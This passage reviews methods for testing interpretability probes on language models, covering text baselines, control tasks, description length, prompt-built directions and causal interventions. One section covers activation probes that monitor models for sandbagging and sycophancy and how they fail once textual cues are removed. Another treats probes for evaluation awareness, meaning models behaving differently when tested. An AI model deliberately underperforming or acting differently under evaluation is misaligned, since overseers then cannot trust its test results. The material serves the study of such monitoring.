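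The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board still has clear support when the probe uses "mine or theirs" labels, but the linear probe with black and white labels gives it no support. Only interventions can show whether the model uses this representation.

The results for truth depend on how Marks and Tegmark's probes were trained. For most single datasets, the text floor is near chance, because a classifier that only counts words cannot work out, for example, which country a city is in. For number comparisons, the floor is 0.97 to 0.99, so high accuracy on those datasets is weak evidence that a model represents truth.

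Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons were right on 97% of Spanish–English translations, where the text classifier was at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations reached 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations, against a floor of 0.50. Wording cannot easily explain these results, so the claim that these models have a direction for truth still stands.

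Training on only one kind of statement worked much less well. After training on "larger than" statements, the smaller model's probe got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right, and the larger model's probe got 55%. The text classifier got 0%, because the wording that had signalled truth now signalled falsehood. Garg does not calculate recovered shares in such cases, since a floor far below chance does not measure what the text reveals.

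The claim about users, which Chen and colleagues made in 2024, remains unproven. Garg's text classifier matched the published probes for all four attributes. It did about as well with only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues were in what the user wrote. These users were language models playing people with a given age or education. When the classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues must have come from the writing model's style. The recovered shares for users mean very little, because a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between probe and floor is large compared with headroom of 0.02 to 0.08.

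All of this comes from an October 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. For every claim except Othello, Garg guessed a ceiling of 1, which makes a positive share too low if the real ceiling is lower. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share, so the two errors work in opposite directions and their net effect is unknown.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The linear probe for black and white discs closes 33% of the gap between 1 and the score of a baseline that uses only the square and the move number. If the baseline also uses the players' most recent squares, this falls to 24%. With the full record of placements, it falls to −30%, meaning the probe scores below the baseline. A baseline that also simulated flips would score 1, so no probe could beat it. Garg recommends choosing the baseline based on the scientific question before looking at any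 probe scores, or reporting several baselines if there is no obvious choice.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a text-only baseline from a probe's score can undervalue activations that complement the text. Suppose 90% of the words in a text have only one possible part of speech, and a classifier given only the word is right on half of the rest. It scores 95%. Suppose also that the activations identify the part of speech only for the ambiguous words, and a probe on them guesses right for a third of the others. The probe scores 40%, which is 55 points below the baseline, even though the activations contain the information needed to classify the words that the baseline gets wrong.

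Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline as well:

gain = score(baseline and activation) − score(baseline alone)

In the example, a probe with both sources could score 100%, a gain of 5 points.

Hewitt and colleagues used the first layer of RoBERTa, which represents words without context, as the baseline. Ordinary comparisons suggested that later layers gradually lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they mainly lose what the first layer already contained and keep what the model has added from context. It made no difference to the results for named entities and sentiment.

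Garg argues that the conditional gain should also be compared with a ceiling. In the meta-analysis experiment, which used linear predictors throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed. The headroom, or largest possible gain, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain stayed at about 95% of the headroom. For Othello, where the ceiling doesn't change, the two methods lead to the same conclusion. The conditional gain was −0.001 for black and white discs and 0.18 for "mine or theirs".

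This is a good reason to estimate a ceiling when comparing different kinds of data. For most language-model probes, though, nobody knows the ceiling, and dividing by an assumed one adds little. Conditional probing is then the better measure of what the activations contribute, because it does not mark them down for lacking information that the text supplies. But it requires access to the activations, whereas a text floor requires only the inputs, labels and data splits, so outsiders can use one to check a published score without running the model.

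### Scores after removing the giveaways

Another way to test a probe is to remove the text that reveals the answer. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 conference paper, does this for probes that monitor models for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The system prompt or the model's written reasoning often mentions the behaviour. Filtering out these mentions reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

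The paper also tests models trained to behave in these ways without mentioning it. AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so the sandbagging probe barely worked. The training may have changed how the models store the behaviour, which could explain some of the drop, but the filtering experiment also suggests that the scores depend on the input text. This matters for safety because people want to monitor activations mainly to catch behaviour that the text does not reveal.

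*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes the same problem in probes meant to detect whether a model saw particular texts during training. Liu and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on a standard test set. But the texts the model had seen were older than those it had not, and other researchers have shown that a classifier can separate such sets without using the model. When both groups came from the same dataset, Liu and colleagues' probe scored 0.540 and 0.519. The models had seen the texts only once or twice, so any memory of them may also have been too weak to detect.

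A floor is itself an estimate, so subtracting it from a probe's score adds uncertainty to the result. Braun tried to correct the probe's accuracy at each layer by subtracting an estimated baseline, and one result appeared significant (p = 0.0075). But the baseline changed considerably when Braun re-estimated it from different random splits of the data, and p rose to 0.0745 once the test allowed for this. For example, if a probe scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.02, and the floor is 0.76 with an independent standard error of 0.03, the difference is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.036.

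A model's output can also explain part of a probe's score. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) studied probes that predict how badly a model will predict each next token. In GPT-2, the probe's rank correlation with the model's error fell from 0.549 to 0.282 when Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence (the probability it gave its favourite token) and the length of the activation vector. Almost all of the drop came from confidence. Across 13 models from six families, the two controls removed 57.7% of the signal on average.

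Given this result, anyone who can already see the model's output probabilities would learn much less from the probe than its raw score suggests. The result does not mean that 57.7% of the signal was spurious, because the model computes its confidence, unlike the wording of the input.

### When the text states the property

Someone who writes "now that I've retired" has given a good clue to their age, and a model that understood the sentence might well represent their age. A classifier that counts words would also get the age right. The text baseline can therefore be high because the text states what the model represents, so a high baseline doesn't show that the model has no representation of the user.

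Garg accepts this point. A probe would score about 0.97 if the model had worked out the user's socioeconomic status, but it could also score that high if the activations only retained words from the input that suggest that status. Conditional probing does not distinguish these cases, because the gain is close to zero in both.

Better evidence comes from texts whose wording suggests the wrong value of the property. For example, a user might write, "My grandmother has just retired, and I'm choosing a university." A classifier that had learned to associate retirement with age might label this user as old, while a model that tracks who is speaking should not. The truth probes passed a similar test when they worked on statements whose wording had nothing in common with their training data.

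Researchers could also compare how many labelled examples each method needs. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn. Garg's text classifiers learned from datasets of 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. If a probe on the activations needed only fifty conversations to reach the same accuracy, the model would have made the attribute much more accessible than the raw text does. To draw that conclusion, researchers would need to check, using randomised labels, that the probe had not simply learned the task from its labels.

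## How much of the score comes from the probe and the prompt

A text baseline measures how much of a probe's score the input explains, but the score also depends on choices the researcher made. A trained classifier can memorise labels from its training data, and a direction computed from two sets of prompts can change when someone rewords the prompts.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on from a language model's activations may be detecting the part of speech, or it may be identifying the word and outputting the label that word usually had in training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising each word's label.

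They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in real text. They then relabelled the data so that each word had its random tag wherever it appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, every "dog" was labelled an adverb. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels and tested it on other sentences. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its activation and memorising that word's tag. On words that never appeared in training, it can do no better than chance.

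Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

Hewitt and Liang obtained these figures (in percent) on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

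A hidden layer lets a probe combine features in nonlinear ways. A layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by more than 21 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the layer to 10 units removed much of the probe's ability to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular precaution, did not help.

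Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make it easier for the probe to identify the word, which is a good clue to its part of speech.

Their figures also show a weakness in the method, because how well the same kind of probe memorises depends on the activations, so control accuracy does not measure the probe alone. The linear probe's control accuracy (its accuracy minus its selectivity) was 71.2% on the first layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same problem. Its method, which gets the labels by prompting the language model, reached 74% on a control task and so looked like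 the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues object that a weaker probe is not more truthful just because it is weaker. They measure a probe's error as the average number of bits needed to encode the right label using the probe's predictions. This error has two parts:

probe's error = H(T | R) + the probe's own shortfall

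Here H(T | R) is again the uncertainty about the label that remains given the activation. The shortfall is never negative, so no probe overestimates the information in the activations, and the probe with the lowest error gives the closest estimate. Choosing a weaker probe can only make the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

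They also criticise the control task, which gives each word a single tag although "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising, even though memory for words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang found that their more flexible probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that the probe combined cues from the activation in a way that misrepresents the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the simpler probe is more likely to mislead, because it made more errors overall.

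Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equation to defend the original distinction. A low error can come from informative activations or from a small shortfall, so a researcher who compares two models by their probes' errors may mistake a better-fitted probe for richer activations. Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are nearly equivalent controls, but their experiments support this less well than they claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria based on these two controls was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and bits within one criterion gives similarly low correlations, but criteria that correlate so weakly will often select different probes.

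Pimentel and colleagues are right about how to estimate the amount of information in a representation. But the raw text already contains all of that information, so a simple probe's success is more useful as evidence that the model has made it easy to use.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) presents a way to measure how easy the information in activations is to use. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob also needs the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

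The online code is the easier version to run, and it doesn't require Alice to send the probe. She sends the first few labels uncompressed, and she and the receiver train identical probes on them. Alice uses her probe to compress the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The total message is short only if the probe learns from few examples.

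Suppose a probe has to predict 1,000 yes-or-no labels from either of two sets of activations. With both sets, it eventually gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, so encoding a label takes 0.074 bits. If the probe needs ten labels to learn this from one set, at one bit each, the total is 10 + 990 × 0.074, or about 83 bits. If it needs 500 labels with the other set, the total is 500 + 500 × 0.074, or 537 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same.

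Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell, the first figure is for real labels and the second for control labels:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took about 75% more bits to encode. The random labels took more bits in all ten probe settings, even though the probe was more accurate on them in eight. Which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy also depended on the random seed, while layer 1 always ranked ahead by code length.

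Their alternative method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units. It kept 33 to 75 units in each of the probe's later layers for the real labels, and 137 to 481 for the random labels.

Description length therefore largely removes the need to choose a probe's size by hand. Obvious cues in the wording also reduce the number of bits needed to send the labels, so researchers still need a text baseline, which they can get by running the online code on the text alone.

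### Directions built from contrasting prompts

Finding a difference-of-averages direction doesn't require training a classifier that could memorise labels. But when the direction comes from two contrasting sets of prompts, the researcher still has to write those prompts.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied this problem in probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness matters because safety tests are uninformative if models behave differently during them. Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair introduced the same tasks, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the introductions.

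Noël used each direction to separate 400 other texts labelled "testing" or "deployment". The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël then correlated the score with the logarithm of model size in four Qwen2.5 models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. In these three pairs, the evaluation prompt was the same, and told the model that a team was overseeing a trial:

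| Ordinary-use prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first prompt would report that larger models are more aware of evaluation, while one who used the last would report that they are less aware. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had published correlations with opposite signs, and both fall within Noël's range.

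Four points are very few for a correlation, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël tested whether the slopes were noise by computing each one separately on two halves of the 400 texts. Across the 36 pairs, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the halves' smaller size. The slopes therefore mostly don't depend on which texts Noël used, though they could still depend on the choice of models.

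The directions also depended on the prompts. When Noël built a direction twice from the same prompt pair, using different tasks, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, but this average includes comparisons between directions that share a prompt. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in the directions to a component common to all pairs, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 between directions with no prompt in common.

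The score of 0.9995 is unusually high because both sides used the same tasks, which largely cancelled out in the subtraction. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. Manek's prompts varied more in wording, and the direction from one item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction, so more items do help in designs of that kind.

Other concepts show similar effects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that adding unrelated instructions changed the truth direction in most layers, though less than a request of the same length to judge whether a statement was true. But directions with a low cosine between them can still have similar effects on a model's behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built directions from the same data with different prompt templates and added them to the model's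 activations. The cosines between the directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. The changes in Noël's scores are therefore stronger evidence of prompt dependence than the cosines.

### Why more prompts help and more test items do not

Generalizability theory is a method from educational and psychological testing for measurements that depend on several choices at once. It estimates how much measurement error comes from each source, such as the raters, the questions or the occasion, whereas classical test theory lumps all the error together (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). Noël measures models, and the sources of error include the prompts and the test items.

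Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between models. Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and prompt, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the prompt. In the table above, the smallest model scores highest with the everyday-chat prompt and second lowest with the app prompt. Testing on thousands more texts would measure each ranking more precisely but wouldn't show which one is right.

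The reliability of a ranking of the models is:

reliability = M / (M + MP/k + MI/n + E/(kn))

M is the variance due to the model, MP to the interaction of model and prompt, and MI to the interaction of model and test items. E is the remaining variance. The study uses k prompt pairs and n sets of items. A prompt that raised every model's score equally would not change the ranking, so the formula leaves such effects out.

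Suppose M is 1, MP is 10, MI is 1 and E is 0. With one prompt pair and one set of items, reliability is 1/12, or 0.08. Using ten sets of items raises it only to 0.09, because MP still adds 10 to the denominator. Using ten prompt pairs instead raises it to 1/3, or 0.33.

Noël measured an interaction with prompts that was 13.4 times as large as the interaction with items. With one prompt pair, as in the published studies, reliability was 0.018, and an unlimited supply of test items would raise it only to 0.021. An unlimited supply of prompts would raise it to 0.541, still below the usual standard of 0.80. If the models really differed as much as their published scores suggest, about nine prompt pairs would be enough to reach that standard.

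Writing new prompts is better than combining existing ones. Noël's 36 pairs came from only 12 texts, and their combined reliability was 0.26. Treating them as 36 unrelated prompts would have given an estimate of 0.63.

These ratios depend on the models as well as on the method. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that reliability falls when the things measured are alike, even if the instrument is no worse, and recommends also reporting the variance due to wording. If the four Qwen2.5 models were equally aware of evaluation, almost none of the variance in even an excellent probe's scores would come from differences between them.

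Estimates from a handful of models are also very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated the reliability of a combined safety score from five models as 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Noël gives no interval for the 0.8%. Noël repeated the analysis on two other groups of models, and the model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. In both groups, the interaction with prompts was still larger than the one with items, and some prompts still reversed the trend with size.

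Prompts do not always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that, across several language models and three prompting strategies, the strategy and its interaction with the model explained little of the variance. The prompt's effect therefore has to be measured for each kind of score.

### How a meaningless direction can score well

Noël also tested how high a meaningless direction would score. Manek had used 204 questions, each in two versions that differed in the answer letter, and built a direction by averaging the differences in activations between the versions. Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random before averaging. This kept the prompts and the rest of the procedure the same but removed any consistent contrast between the versions.

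Across four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The comparison includes both formats because Manek's released code contained both, with no record of which one produced the published results. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.211, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they averaged 0.220 and 0.203, both higher than the published score of 0.190.

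One reason is the way Noël and the earlier researchers calculate the score. It counts separation in either direction and takes the best layer, so even random separation produces a positive number, for the reasons that apply to any search over layers. The other reason is the test set. Its "testing" texts are multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" texts are real user requests, which a classifier that only counts words can tell apart with an AUROC of 0.993. The two groups' activations differ in so many dimensions that a random direction usually picks up some of the difference. If δ is the difference between the groups' average activations and Σ describes how the activations vary within a group, then for a random direction:

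expected squared separation ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. From this, Noël predicted an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer and observed 0.60. The best of two or three dozen layers would naturally be higher.

The gap between the real score and the control should be judged against how much the control varies, so a score can still be informative when the control reaches 70% of it. For the smallest model, the gap was about two standard deviations with one format but only 0.2 with the other. One of the four models exceeded its control by at least two standard deviations with the first format and two did with the second, but no model did so with both.

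Noël also tried random directions that changed gradually from layer to layer, as real ones do. On Noël's own prompts, real probes needed a higher score to beat these than to beat the sign-reversed directions, because the random directions still changed faster across distant layers and so gave the search more independent chances of a high score. Noël therefore treats the sign-reversed control as the main one. Random directions that ignored the resemblance between layers would make real probes look even worse.

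### The claim that survived

Chaudhary and colleagues reported a correlation of +0.600 between their score and model size across 15 models. Noël estimated how much picking the best layer had inflated each score and subtracted that amount. The correlation fell only to +0.561, because the inflation was substantial but hardly changed with model size.

The result therefore holds after one correction. Noël could not run the meaningless-direction control on it, because that would have required the original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. The correction also does not test whether the trend would hold with other prompts.

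Manek's claim that the most informative layer shifts with model size was less well supported. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case 83%, because many layers scored almost equally well. The location may still shift with size, but choosing the highest-scoring layer is too imprecise to detect it.

Noël's central estimates come from only four models in one family. One person wrote all the prompts, so they may be more or less varied than those other researchers would choose. The study also does not test whether models represent being evaluated. A model could represent this clearly even if these probes measure it badly.

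### Running the controls

A shuffled-label control is informative only if the shuffling preserves the patterns that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

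If the shuffling had ignored position, a probe that detected only position would also have appeared selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in saying that high selectivity means the activations genuinely encode the property.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five models for factors that affect blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally, and used several controls together. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The real probes also generally beat probes on randomly compressed activations. But they beat a classifier based on word counts across most layers in only three of the five models, so passing the shuffled-label test did not settle whether the text explained the score.

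A researcher who builds directions from prompts needs several prompts on each side of the contrast and should report the score from every combination. An average doesn't show how much the scores vary, and a researcher can't estimate that variation from a single prompt.

Researchers also need to choose the layers and processing steps before they see the scores. Noël found 12 ways to carry out the published method that all fit its description. They differed in details such as which layers counted, whether to drop blank tokens and how the file marked line breaks. In an analysis that included these choices, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

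Even a sensible rule for choosing layers can be an artifact of the data that suggested it. Noël recommended leaving out the first and last layers, then tested the rule on new prompts after stating the expected effect in advance. The estimated effect on reliability ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes a related problem in probes that reach their maximum score at several layers. The "best" layer then depends on how the software breaks the tie, and any later experiment at that layer depends on this arbitrary choice.

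## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can beat a text baseline and a control task and still find something that the model never uses. Suppose a small network takes two numbers, a and b, and stores the pair (a, ab). Its output is five times the first entry plus zero times the second. If a is 3 and b is 7, the network stores (3, 21) and outputs 15. A probe that reads the second entry recovers ab perfectly. If a and b vary independently around zero, a linear probe cannot predict ab from the input alone. But changing the second entry from 21 to any other number leaves the output at 15.

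Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that training can leave unused information in real networks too. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe on one of these networks distinguished past from present in other sentences 82.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The figure was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Most of the information came from word embeddings that an earlier model had learned from other text. For another network, starting from random embeddings instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%.

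### Removing a property

The most direct test of use is to delete the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for several grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then deleted the directions that the classifier relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, deletion means

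h′ = h − (h · w)w

which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) if w is (1, 0). They trained a new classifier on what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT identified the right word 94% of the time before any deletion:

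| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

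Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because their measure of importance partly reflects how many dimensions they deleted to remove each property. Grammatical relations look the most important, but removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting any 738 ruins the predictions. If we measure each property's effect relative to random deletion, the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.6. Six properties are too few to establish either result.

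The phrase boundaries are better evidence. Probes identified them with accuracy far above the 59% that always giving the same answer would achieve, yet deleting them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. But in this test, BERT's input included the word it had to identify. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. The last layer may therefore make slight use of them.

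### Swapping activations and adding directions

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

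The swap transfers everything that differs between the two inputs at that location, so the inputs should differ only in the property of interest. Removal tests whether the model can do without that property, while a swap tests whether changing it is enough to change the output.

Adding a direction also tests whether a change is enough to alter the output, but the direction must first be estimated. For rhyming couplets, *What's the Plan?* averages a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracts the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplies the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token should make the model end its next line with a word like "rain". In one example, Gemma2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After an edit towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light",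 so the edit changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

### Rhymes in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3

Pochinkov and colleagues count decodable information about future text as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence takes no planning. For a model to count as planning, they require a representation that causes it to write a later word and to choose earlier words that suit that word.

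Couplets let researchers test both whether a probe can decode a piece of information and whether the model uses it. The second line has to end in a rhyme for the first, but the model writes several other words before the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in the ICML workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in fourteen models from three families. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and let each model write its own. They then trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the newline token that ends the first line.

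In ordinary text, a probe trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token was. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and the probe at the newline did far better. Ma and Rui also compared the probe at the newline with one at the next token, the first the model writes. In Gemma-3, the newline probe's largest lead in accuracy at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

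A study that used only probes could have concluded that all three families learn to plan rhymes as they grow. Ma and Rui went on to swap activations between pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While a model worked on "fright", they inserted its activations from "fear", either at the last word or at the newline, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs and 20 completions per pair. These are the results of swapping every layer at once:

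| Model | Rhymes changed by a swap at the last word (%) | Rhymes changed by a swap at the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhymes in response to the newline. In Gemma-3-12B, the rhyme was also clearly more decodable at the newline than at the next token, but none of the 100 completions changed. The newline attends to the word before it, so its activation can encode the rhyme even if no later computation uses it.

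When Ma and Rui swapped one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 of 62, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Around layer 30, swaps at the last word stopped working and swaps at the newline began to work. This makes it less likely that the newline has an effect only when a researcher inserts something there. If later tokens normally took the rhyme from the last word, swaps there should have kept working in those layers.

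Ma and Rui traced the transfer to attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. Swapping the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect, and swapping the three that attended most to the last word had almost none. Swapping the top five together changed 46% of rhymes. A stricter test, which changed only what these heads received from the last word, changed 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the effect of swapping the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Swapping random sets of heads had no effect.

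Five pairs of prompts are a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Ma and Rui also added directions, using more data, and found an effect at the newline of 85% to 95% in Gemma-3-27B and almost none in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3-70B. *What's the Plan?* tested 23 models and found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

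*What's the Plan?* nevertheless describes planning as universal in models with at least a billion parameters, because directions added at the last word of the first line changed every model's rhymes. This claim seems too strong. The model has to rhyme with that word, so changing its activation may be much like changing the word in the prompt. Better evidence comes from a test in the paper that hides the first line and the final word of the second. The models still often filled the gap with a word from the original rhyme family, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line already led towards that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the internal features of Qwen-3 models and found that even the large ones seldom planned far ahead in couplets.

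### When deletion leaves the property behind

An intervention can also fail to show whether a model uses a property. Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found, then take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the model needs the property and a small loss as evidence that it does not. Jiang checked whether this deletion removes the property at all, using small networks trained on tasks such as parity, which requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

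After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In one network trained on parity, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

Jiang explains this with a model that stores a yes-or-no answer y twice in its activation, as (y, y). If the probe reads the first entry, deleting that entry's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry. If the model also reads the first entry, its accuracy collapses even though y is still available. If the model reads the second entry, its accuracy doesn't change even though it needs y. The change in accuracy depends on which entry the model reads, so it cannot show whether the model needs y.

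Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. On parity and a task about reordering three items, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 3.9%. The small losses from deleting one direction were therefore misleading.

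Repeated deletion can remove too much. On a task that required counting nested brackets, Jiang deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions in a transformer's layer. The transformer lost 93% of its accuracy above chance, but it also lost 59% when the 100 directions were random. The difference was much clearer with 32 directions, where it lost 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

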